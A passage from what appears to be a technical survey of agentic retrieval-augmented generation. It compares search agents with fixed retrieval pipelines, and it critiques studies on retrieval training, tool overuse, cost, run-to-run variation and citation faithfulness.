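$R$ is the score of the final answer, and in both cases the model finishes the run, choosing new queries along the way. If the model can't find the college without the biography, its chance of a right answer stays near 5%, and the biography is worth about 0.90. This value depends on the model as well as the document, so the same biography is worth almost nothing to a model that already knows where Achebe studied.

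Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, tried to measure how each retrieved document affected the rest of an agent's run. They ran a ReAct-style agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The agent could search up to four times and read up to ten documents per search. The researchers removed each document it had read from the results, one at a time, and reran the rest of the trajectory. They excluded runs that ended after one turn, which left 23,322 deletions.

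One of the questions asks for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, without giving her party doesn't answer the question, but it is useful because the agent can put her name into the next search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a passage bridge evidence.

The comparison used two scores for each document. Static usefulness measured whether a model's answer improved when it was given the question and only that document. Causal usefulness combined three effects of deleting the document: a worse final answer, a next query that found fewer relevant documents, and a longer run.

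| | Deletion hurt the run | Deletion did not hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Document helps on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Document does not help on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

A document's static usefulness was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the run (rank correlation −0.026). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that about a third of the documents were essential to the search but looked useless on their own.

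The 35.7% figure is probably much too high. Only 3.3% of documents had any static usefulness, because a single document rarely answers a two-hop question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that almost any document that mattered to the run would therefore be counted in the 35.7%. When they repeated the analysis with search-engine scores in place of the reading test, the share of bridge documents was 27.2%, but that check excluded the 59% of cases in which two scoring methods disagreed.

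A more serious problem is that the combined score adds the three effects after rescaling them, so a document can count as useful because removing it added a turn, even if the final answer improved slightly. On average, deleting a document raised the answer's score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lengthened the run by 0.13 turns. Deleting any text also changes the model's input, which can change the course of the run regardless of what the text said. A control test that only shuffled the documents would have shown how often this happens. Without one, the study supports the claim that static usefulness is a poor guide to causal usefulness, but not the claim that a third of documents are essential.

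A second experiment looked at how documents influence the agent's next query. Names that occurred mainly in relevant documents appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the idea that a good document supplies a search term. However, the test as described doesn't exclude names already in the question, which would tend to occur both in relevant documents and in later queries. The researchers also expected useful names to carry over more often from bridge documents than from documents that help on their own, but the full sample didn't confirm this.

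### Rewarding the whole run

Deleting documents one at a time is far too slow for training because every deletion requires another run. Reinforcement learning requires less computation. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful runs more likely. The search for Achebe's biography gets credit because it came before a right answer, even though its results didn't contain that answer.

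Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, applied this to retrieval. The model alternates between reasoning and searching, and each search returns the top three passages. The run ends when the model writes an answer or has taken four actions. Training aims to maximize

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a training question and $y$ is the run that the model and the search engine produce, including the retrieved passages. The first term is the average reward over questions and runs. The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a small $\beta$ of 0.001 keeps this penalty light. Unlike the objective in the formal model, this one has no term that penalizes searches, so a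 run with three searches gets the same reward as a run with one if both end in the right answer.

The training program can't maximize this directly, so it makes many small updates that increase

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)}\sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1}\min\Big(\rho_tA_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new probability of token $y_t$ divided by its probability when the model generated the run. The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the run went better than expected and negative if it went worse. An update therefore raises the probability of tokens from good runs and lowers it for tokens from bad ones. Clipping limits each change. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if a token from a good run had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 does not improve the objective any further.

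PPO and GRPO estimate the expected reward differently. PPO, the default here, uses a second network to predict the reward partway through a run. GRPO samples several runs for the same question and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If two of five runs are correct, the average reward is 0.4, so the correct runs are 0.6 above it and the wrong ones 0.4 below.

The mask $I(y_t)$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones, so the update uses only the model's own tokens. Without it, a successful run with 60 tokens of queries and reasoning and 500 tokens of Wikipedia would mostly train the model to generate that Wikipedia text. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the mask raised average exact match over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

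Search-R1 scored highest, at 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for the same family of models with one search and no further training, and 27.6% with reinforcement learning but no search. Jin and colleagues did not test a model that always searches once and is trained to answer from the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to read passages and give short answers in the expected form rather than from choosing searches. The results also varied a lot with the training setup. The same model reached only 35.0% when trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

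This reward doesn't penalize extra searches, so training puts little pressure on the model to drop them. In one example, the trained model had to name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. It found that the singer was Britney Spears, then that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, which answers the question. It then searched for "McComb, Mississippi location". Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model verifying its answer. But just before the search, the model wrote that it still needed to find out "which city and state that is". This reads more like a misunderstanding, though the written thought may not reflect the reason for the search.

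A reward for the final answer alone also treats a run that fails at the last step like one that went wrong from the start. Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, instead gave each search its own reward:

$$r_t=\text{cov}_t-\text{cov}_{t-1}-c_t$$

$\text{cov}_t$ is the share of the necessary documents the model has collected by step $t$, and $c_t$ is a penalty for the query. If the Achebe question requires two documents and the penalty is 0.05, a search that finds one of them gets a reward of 0.45, and a search that finds nothing new gets −0.05. This reward fixes both problems, but it works only for training questions where someone has already listed the necessary documents.

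Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, avoided such lists by training a second model to read a whole run, criticize it and give it a score between 0 and 1. They added 0.3 times that score to the reward for a correct answer. On the text questions in GAIA, this raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.9%. When they also let the agent retry with the written criticism during training, accuracy rose to 43.7%. These are 35, 38 and 45 correct answers out of 103, so the effect of the score alone could easily be chance. A model that grades reasoning may also reward runs that merely look careful.

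Other agents search too little. In *WebSeer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed that agents often put together a plausible answer from the first results instead of looking for more. The small searching model in the delegation experiment behaved similarly, almost never running a second search before its extra training. During training, the researchers let their model submit an answer, see how closely it matched the reference, and continue searching if the match was poor, but each further attempt reduced the reward. In the final test, the model had only one attempt.

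With the same kind of local search, their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 78.9% on four question sets like those it was trained on, while a Search-R1 model of the same size averaged 69.1%. On three other sets, their model averaged 59.1% and Search-R1 52.7%. The models also differed in training examples and tools, so longer searching may not explain the whole gap.

### Finding the evidence and stopping

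The number of searches may be a poor predictor of success if some agents search too little and others too much. Qi Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, running six models with the same harness and search engine on 830 hard questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the gold documents, which contained enough information to work out each answer.

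| Model | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

The most accurate model made the fewest searches, and the least accurate made the most. All the models used the same search engine, so the differences in what they found must come from their queries. By one measure, the weakest model repeated a nearly identical query in 5.0% of its moves, while GLM 5.1 never did.

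Some models might simply be better at everything, so Qi Liu and colleagues also compared models on the same question. On 366 questions, some models found a gold document and others didn't. The models that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others, so models without a gold document could almost never answer from memory or by a lucky guess.

The gap of more than 70 points doesn't isolate the effect of finding the document, because stronger models were more likely to find it and may also be better at using it. Qi Liu and colleagues estimated that differences in the evidence found account for 56 to 60% of each stronger model's advantage over gpt-oss-120b on the same questions. The test questions are deliberately obscure, and models without the document would presumably be right more often on easier ones.

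On questions where the models disagreed, the correct models made an average of 14 fewer searches. Incorrect runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones, and roughly half to two thirds of the incorrect runs never found a gold document. This doesn't mean that limiting searches would make a model more accurate, because a model can stop once it has the answer and has good reason to continue until then.

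Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new relevant document, depending on the model. Useful documents tended to appear early or not at all. Qi Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86 to 92% of each model's correct answers. This estimate is an upper bound because they did not stop the runs at 20 searches. They counted correct runs in which the model had found a gold document within the first 20 searches or had never needed one, and assumed that it would have given the same answer at that point.

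More searching can also fail because the model is looking in the wrong place. The answer to one question was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho, and one clue was that the state borders a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state was outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues, and answered with a Himalayan bird after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and found Idaho after 37 searches. On another question, Kimi failed after 90 searches spent testing successive guesses, while GLM identified a key person and succeeded in 37 searches.

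For five of the six models, failure to find any gold document explained 52 to 64% of errors. In the remaining errors, the model had a gold document but still answered incorrectly or not at all. Searching again doesn't help a model that has misread a document it already has. These results suggest that a useful stopping rule should depend on the evidence found rather than the number of searches, but Qi Liu and colleagues did not build such a rule.

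### Needless calls

A tool call is needless if the model would have done as well without it. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) looked for such calls in school-level math problems. They had each model attempt every problem eight times without tools. They called a problem simple if the model was right at least half the time and complex otherwise, then tested the same model with tools available.

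Google's Gemini 3 called tools about as often when they hurt its accuracy as when they helped. It averaged 0.86 calls on simple problems, where tools lowered its accuracy from 98.0% to 86.5%, and 0.88 on complex ones, where they raised it from 11.9% to 62.9%. Across all the models tested, Zeng and colleagues found an average of 0.93 calls per simple problem.

Sorting the problems by the model's results on eight attempts exaggerates both effects. Some problems land in the simple group because the model got lucky, so their scores would fall on a second test even without tools. Scores on complex problems would likewise rise, because some were put in that group after unlucky attempts. A second round without tools would have measured how much scores shift by chance, but chance can't explain the largest changes, such as the 51-point gain for Gemini 3 on complex problems.

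Zeng and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem to estimate how often each model could solve it without tools. One small model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it almost always solved alone, but often made none on problems it almost never solved alone. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge which problems they can solve without help.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 test environments with tasks that clearly require a tool and tasks that clearly don't. Telling models to avoid unnecessary calls also reduced necessary ones. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool lowered accuracy on hard tasks. But Probe&Prefill cut calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss in accuracy, while the best alternative cut calls by 4.2% at a similar accuracy. A probe is usually a small program trained to read a model's internal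 activity, and prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it.

The two conclusions are compatible if the model has information about whether a tool is necessary but that information has too little influence on what it writes. Toolformer showed a mild version of this, since its token probabilities were a reasonable guide to which questions required a call until the looser rule overrode them.

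Training can also lead a model to overuse tools. Zeng and colleagues found that when only the final answer earned a reward, tool calls increased by as much as 65% during training. A reward that also favored fewer calls reduced them by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without lowering accuracy on math. This is good evidence that much of the overuse came from the reward. Math is a favorable case, however, because a model can often work out the answer without a tool, which it can't do for a question about payments in a private database.

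A needless search can also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, and some contained a false assumption, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Others were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. A good response to these is to point out the problem or decline to answer.

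Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the paper reports that the share of appropriate responses fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search did harm some models, but much less than this reported drop suggests. The nine models' individual scores average 53.6% before search, not 54.7%, and one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the drop, having fallen from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them improved slightly.

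For one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the first search, and accuracy leveled off at around seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising. Toolformer shows the same pattern of diminishing returns, but here raising the limit also made the model steadily less likely to respond appropriately to unanswerable questions.

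A tool call in a successful run doesn't show that the tool mattered. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one run, an agent had to name the material of a glove in a photo. It wrote code that only displayed the same photo again, and then answered.

To see which successes depended on tools, the researchers ran two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, with tools forbidden and also trained a separate model without tools. The agent without tools, the separate model, or both solved 96.0% of the problems that Thyme had solved with tools, and 93.2% of those that DeepEyesV2 had. Counting a success by either alternative makes the overlap larger than comparing with only one would. But a direct comparison for DeepEyesV2 also showed little net benefit. In cases where the agent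 called a tool, having tools turned a wrong answer into a right one 9.3% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.4% of the time.

These agents worked with images already in their input, so a model could often see the answer without cropping anything. Search is different when the fact is missing from both the model and its input, as the 2.2% success rate in the experiment by Qi Liu and colleagues shows. Removing the tool and rerunning the agent is just as good a test for search agents, and it is much more informative than counting calls.

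All of these studies judge a call by its effect on the answer. By that standard, looking up the year University College, Ibadan opened is a waste if the model can already give the right answer, 1948. But the search also returns a passage the reader can check, which an answer from memory doesn't provide. If the reward penalized every call that left the answer unchanged, the model would learn to skip that search.

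## Runtime choice compared with a fixed pipeline

A fixed pipeline also gives the reader a retrieved passage to check, and it uses a predictable amount of compute. The main reason to let a model choose the steps is therefore to answer questions that a fixed pipeline handles badly.

A fixed pipeline suits the many questions that need only one search. Programmers can tune each module separately and know in advance how long a query will take. If an answer is wrong, they can find out whether the search missed the passage or the model misread it, and fix the module responsible for every later user.

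The agent has the clearest advantage on a question like the one about Achebe's university, where the second query needs a name from the first result. An agent can also work around a flaw that the system's programmers didn't foresee. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes a pipeline that kept only one chunk per document, and for one question it kept the wrong chunk. The agent found the same chunk on its third search, put the missing date back into its query, and found the right chunk on its fourth. On 18 of the study's 120 questions, the agent found the relevant document only after the first round, and its answers to those questions scored well above the pipeline's. In other cases, the freedom to choose its own searches led the agent to plausible but wrong evidence.

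A clean comparison would keep the index, the reranker and the language model the same and vary only whether the model chooses the steps at runtime or a developer fixes them in advance, but few studies do this.

### Ordinary lookups

Ferrazzi and colleagues compared their enhanced pipeline, which had a router, a rewriter and a reranker, to an agent that had one search tool and took at most three turns. They tested the parts separately on up to four collections: finance questions (FiQA), general questions (NQ), claims to verify (FEVER) and an English grammar forum (CQADupStack).

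The first test was whether the system searched when it should. Half the queries needed a search and half were off the subject. The agent did slightly better than the router on finance and grammar, but on FEVER its recall was only 49.3% and its F1 score 64.6%. Recall $R$ is the share of queries needing a search for which the agent searched. Precision $P$ is the share of its searches that were needed. F1 combines the two, so we can work out the precision:

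$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{64.6\times49.3}{2\times49.3-64.6}\approx 94\%$$

The agent skipped the search for about 127 of the 250 queries that needed one, and searched for about 8 of the 250 that didn't. The paper's text wrongly attributes the low recall to searching too often. Naïve RAG, which always searches, has 100% recall and 50% precision, which confirms that unnecessary searches lower precision, not recall. A developer who believed the paper's explanation would make the agent search even less often. FEVER's claims concern facts from Wikipedia, so the model may have skipped searches because it could answer from memory.

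The second test compared ways of rewriting the query. The scores are nDCG at 10.

| Collection | Original question | Pipeline's rewriter | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| NQ | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| FEVER | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| CQADupStack | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Average | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |

The agent's average lead of 2.8 points comes mostly from NQ. On finance and grammar, the user's original words worked better than either kind of rewriting.

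The third test allowed each system to improve its list of documents. The pipeline used rewriting and reranking and averaged 49.5 on finance and grammar. The agent, which could search again instead, averaged 43.9, lower than the 45.5 for a single plain search. It searched again only 10% of the time, and 53% of the documents it got were the same as before. But the agent had no reranker, so much of its 5.6-point gap with the pipeline may come from the reranker. Developers can easily put one inside the agent's search tool, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend.

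A language model judged whether each final answer to a finance question was correct and complete. With a 32-billion-parameter model in both systems, the pipeline scored 95.5% and the agent 91.8%. The pipeline also did better with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The agent did better only with the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

The agent used on average 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long, which is hard to justify for collections like these. However, the test made little use of the agent's strengths, since an average query had one to three relevant documents and the researchers did not specifically choose questions where one result supplies the next query.

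### Harder searches and their price

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used more demanding questions. One of their benchmarks, ViDoRe v3, contains business documents in six languages. Another, BRIGHT, includes tasks such as finding a theorem that helps with a math problem, when the two may share hardly any words. The researchers gave their agent the results of an ordinary embedding search and let it search further before it returned a ranked list.

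The agent scored 8.7 nDCG points higher than a single search with the same embedding model. It took 107.4 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 for the single search, and read about 764,000 input tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million, that many tokens would cost about $6 before discounts.

These headline numbers come from different sets of runs. The 8.7-point gain is the average of Claude Opus 4.5's gains on ViDoRe (4.9 points) and BRIGHT (12.5 points). The researchers measured time and tokens only on ViDoRe and averaged them over two models. On ViDoRe, Opus 4.5 gained 4.9 points in 136 seconds, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gained 2.0 points in 79 seconds.

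A better embedding model improved retrieval with far fewer resources than an agent. On ViDoRe, one search with the stronger embedding model scored 64.4, while the gpt-oss-120b agent with the weaker one scored 62.4. On BRIGHT, the scores were 38.3 and 33.9. Replacing a weak embedding model is probably a better first step than building an agent.

Agents use so many tokens partly because the harness sends the whole context back to the model after each search. If the instructions take $p$ tokens and each search returns $r$, a run with $n$ searches requires $n+1$ model calls and reads

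$$(n+1)\,p+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,r$$

tokens, ignoring the model's own text. With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 5,000 per search, one search costs 7,000 tokens and four cost 55,000. Discounts for repeated text soften this. The number of searches wasn't the only factor in the NVIDIA test, because gpt-oss-120b made an average of 2.4 searches and Opus 4.5 made 9.2, yet both read about the same number of tokens. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues don't explain why.

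The better argument for the agent is that it worked on both benchmarks without changes. INF-X-Retriever, which is specialized for BRIGHT, beat the agent there by 63.4 to 50.9. On ViDoRe, INF-X-Retriever scored 51.0, or 62.3 with the agent's embedding model. Both scores were below that of a single search, and well below the agent's 69.2. Specializing makes sense for a company with one stable collection. If a company has many collections, or one that keeps changing, repeatedly tuning a pipeline may cost more than using the agent.

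### Searching in steps compared with having the right documents

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 11 models tested did better when searching in steps than when simply given the correct documents.

The researchers used 1,186 chemistry questions, each requiring one to four linked facts. In the "gold" condition, the model received exactly the paragraphs from which the question was written, about 190 tokens per fact. In the step-by-step condition, a program searched with the original question, and the model then chose whether to answer or write another query, with a limit of five searches. Before each new query, the model wrote a partial answer, which stayed in its context. The percentages are the share of questions answered correctly.

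| Model | No documents | Gold documents | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 68.1 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 39.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
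| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of the solvent used in a certain reaction. A model given both the paragraph that names the solvent and the one that gives its boiling point has to identify the solvent and connect it to the right number before it writes anything. A model working in steps first writes "The solvent is toluene", which makes "toluene boiling point" a likely next query. The passages it retrieves next are then mostly about toluene.

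Writing out a step such as "The solvent is toluene" would also help a model that is given the gold documents, but GPT-4o wrote an average of only 10 tokens in that condition. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the gold documents and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, which closed 85% of the gap to its score when searching step by step. For the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning closed 81% and 78% of the gap. Most of the advantage of searching step by step therefore came from the extra reasoning, which doesn't require more searches.

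The remaining advantage was 2.9 to 3.9 points. Astaraki and colleagues attribute it to matching each search to the reasoning so far. They may be right, but the step-by-step condition also supplied much more text, with ten passages of up to 220 words per search. Some of those passages may have contained a synonym or a definition that the gold paragraphs lacked. Giving the model the same passages all at once would have distinguished between the two explanations.

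Retrieval also made some answers worse. Astaraki and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly from memory but incorrectly after searching:

$$\text{suppression rate}=\frac{\text{right without documents, wrong after searching}}{\text{right without documents}}$$

The rate averaged 6.7%. It was highest for Mistral Large (14.1%) and Llama 3.3 (11.7%), and lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.4%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.7%). A passage about a chemically similar compound can cause this because it adds that compound's name to the context, which makes the name a more likely answer. Training models to trust supplied text probably adds to the effect.

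For Mistral Large, 14.1% is about 54 of the 383 questions it had answered correctly from memory. Some of those first answers must have been lucky guesses that the model might have missed on a second try even without documents, so the true suppression rates are probably somewhat lower. On average, suppression affected only about 2.5% of all questions, while step-by-step retrieval raised accuracy from 37% to 81%.

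Compared with answering from the gold documents, searching in steps had a larger downside for some models. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only when it searched in steps, but it missed about 11% that it could answer from the gold documents, so its overall score rose by just 2.7 points. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the two methods succeeded on different questions.

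On questions the models couldn't answer from memory, step-by-step retrieval averaged 77.9% accuracy when the searches covered every linked fact needed for the answer and 49.2% when they missed at least one. GPT-5 often answered after a single search even when a question had three or four steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's one-search answers were mostly to simpler questions, which may help explain why it scored higher with searching even though GPT-5 could answer more from memory.

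### Asking the same question ten times

An agent can take different steps when it gets the same question twice. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) measured how much this affects retrieval in a product-documentation system that Adobe uses. They ran each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether the agent retrieved the page known to contain the answer.

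The agent found the page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%. If every question had the same 61.5% chance in each independent run, the agent would find the page all ten times for fewer than 1% of them, so most questions were either reliably easy or reliably hard. For the remaining 18.5%, about 137 questions, the agent found the page in some runs but not others, with an overall success rate of 57%.

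Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question, and a language model judged the two answers not equivalent in about a quarter of the pairs. For each non-equivalent pair, the researchers identified the first step at which the runs differed. This was a retrieval step in 43.9% of these pairs, including 20.1% in which the runs first differed in the number of searches in the first round. For a question about usage reports, one run began with four searches, including one on audit logs, and another began with three. Programmers could fix the number of first-round searches in advance, but the researchers haven't tested whether this would make the answers more consistent.

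The agent also compares poorly with a non-agentic system that searched once and found the right page 61.8% of the time. If that system searched with the user's own words, it would retrieve the same pages on every run, so the share of questions for which it found the right page in all ten runs would also be close to 61.8%. The agent kept searching in 89.8% of the runs in which it had already found the page.

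With the extra searching, the agent's answers scored 97.0% for covering the whole question, compared with 74.4% for the simple system. But the retrieved documents supported only 82.9% of the agent's claims, compared with 95.7% of the simple system's, and the agent's claims were slightly less accurate. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers did not check its scores against human ones. The agent may still be the better choice for a user who needs a broad overview, but probably not for one who will act on each sentence.

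Open-ended research varies far more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They compared the sets of names and web addresses in each pair of reports with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

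$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The median was 0.12 for names of things such as companies, products and hacker groups. A typical report contained 162 names, so two such reports would share about 35. The median for citations was just over 0.01, so two reports with 79 addresses each would share one or two.

This result comes from one system and one prompt. Two reports can cite different pages for the same claim, and they can differ without either being wrong because a broad prompt has many good answers. The reports agreed most on countries and hacker groups, of which there are relatively few, and hardly at all on techniques and software. Still, someone who reruns the prompt to check a report will get almost entirely new sources, and a claim's absence from the second report is weak evidence against it.

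Run-to-run variation also makes small differences between systems less reliable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents in which detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 tasks took about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the improvement quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Search agents may need more or fewer runs, but for both kinds of agent, a 1-point lead from a single run of each system is weak evidence.

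### Paying for the choice once, or only when needed

A developer can avoid the cost of running an agent on every question by using one to design a fixed pipeline. *Agentic AutoRAG* (Strand, Jakob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system writes an exam from a company's documents and tests a pipeline on it. A model then sorts the failures into those where the search missed the relevant passage and those where the answering model misused it. A second model uses these results, along with prices and rankings of available components, to propose the next pipeline. After 30 trials, the developer chooses from the pipelines with the best combinations of accuracy and cost.

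On a collection of healthcare documents, the typical best pipeline answered 77% of the exam correctly at 0.074 cents per query. The best competing method, a statistical optimizer, reached 71.5% at 0.128 cents. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the systems used the same exam to choose their pipelines. The comparison was between two ways to design a pipeline, so it doesn't show that the resulting pipeline can replace an agent at runtime.

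Strand and colleagues tested pipelines on multi-hop questions, limiting each pipeline to one round of search. The best ones averaged 82.5% on HotpotQA, where questions combine two Wikipedia paragraphs, and 33.0% on MuSiQue, where they need up to four linked facts. Strand and colleagues attribute the low MuSiQue score to this limit, since later searches in MuSiQue depend on earlier results. The HotpotQA collection had only about 19,000 short documents, and many of its questions name or describe both things they ask about, so a well-tuned search can often find both paragraphs in one round.

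Another option is to keep the loop but run it with a small model trained only to search. Chroma (2026) built such a model, with 20 billion parameters, because search loops with the largest models are slow and expensive. In November, Microsoft (2026) released Retriever 1, which searches, reviews the results and passes a question to a larger model only if necessary. These figures come from Microsoft's own tests. Evidence recall is the share of the necessary evidence that the system found.

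| Setting | Evidence recall | Median time | 95th-percentile time | Large-model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model directs the search | 71% | 5.09 s | 10.53 s | 8,873 |
| Retriever 1, large model if needed | 64% | 0.76 s | 7.14 s | 1,453 |
| Retriever 1 alone | 61% | 0.83 s | 1.56 s | 0 |
| Neither model | 56% | 0.50 s | 0.62 s | 0 |

The combined setting cut the median time by 85% and large-model tokens by 83.6%, but recall fell by 7 points. The median understates the wait for some users because only 20% of queries went to the larger model, and the slowest queries still took more than 7 seconds. Sending those 20% to the larger model added only 3 points of recall over Retriever 1 alone, so an application that always needs a quick reply might do without the larger model.

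Databricks trained its search model with a penalty for each step that doesn't improve the result, much like the cost term in the formal model. Wang, Li and colleagues report in *Adaptive Instructed-Retriever* that the model matched Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on seven benchmarks and took 5.8 seconds per query, less than half as long as either. A heavier penalty produces a faster model that finds less, so the company can train several versions and choose one for each use.

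A small model needs this special training. In *From Intent to Improvement* (2026), an agent that searches for datasets scored 0.524 nDCG with a 35-billion-parameter model. With an untrained 9-billion-parameter model in the same loop, it scored 0.471, about the same as BM25 with no agent. Training can also be combined with repeated runs. *T-Search* (Tsymboi et al., 2026) reports that a trained search model found 56.0% of the relevant evidence in its top ten results, 14.4 points more than its base model. Merging the results of three runs, which makes some use of the variation between them, raised this to 61.3% but took about three times the compute.

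### Questions that justify runtime choice

A developer can compare the two designs by the price of each additional right answer:

$$\frac{C_{\text{agent}}-C_{\text{pipeline}}}{p_{\text{agent}}-p_{\text{pipeline}}}$$

Here $C$ is the cost per question and $p$ is the share of questions answered correctly. Suppose the agent costs 50 cents more per question. If it raises accuracy on simple lookups from 90% to 92%, each additional right answer costs 25 dollars. If it raises accuracy on questions like the supplier one from 10% to 70%, each additional one costs 83 cents. Developers should measure the two kinds separately, because this difference isn't visible in an average over all of a company's questions.

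Runtime choice is easiest to justify when the next query depends on something that neither the user nor the programmer could know beforehand. The supplier question needed the names of subsidiaries, and a question about a café's revenue may need the meaning of a status code that appears only in the data. Runtime choice also makes sense when the collections vary too much to tune a pipeline for each, or when somebody will spend an hour acting on the answer and can easily wait two minutes for it. A fixed pipeline is better suited to a question about a refund policy, because the answer is on one page and should be the same for the thousands of customers who ask.

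Many systems receive both kinds of question, which are often hard to distinguish by their wording. A system can avoid guessing by starting with one cheap search and continuing only if the results are insufficient. With the figures above, sending a fifth of the questions to the agent would add 10 cents per question on average. This works only if the first model recognizes a bad result. If it accepts a similar passage about the wrong company, the question will never reach the agent.

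Even a question that takes three searches may need an agent only at first. If users keep asking it in the same form, developers can watch the agent answer it a few times and then write those three searches into a fixed pipeline.

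## Factual consistency and citations

The comparisons so far mostly scored whether the final answer was right. Someone who has to act on an answer also needs to know what evidence it is based on, and citations are supposed to show that. Calling an answer "factual" can mean that it is true, that the retrieved text supports it, or that it comes with a good citation, and a system can achieve one of these without the others.

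### Four properties of a claim

A claim is true if it matches the facts, and grounded if text retrieved during the run supports it. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that passage when it made the claim.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a correct citation, which supports the claim, and a faithful one, which the model also relied on to make the claim. They define reliance causally, so if the relevant fact in the passage changed, a model that relied on it would have to change its claim or get its evidence elsewhere.

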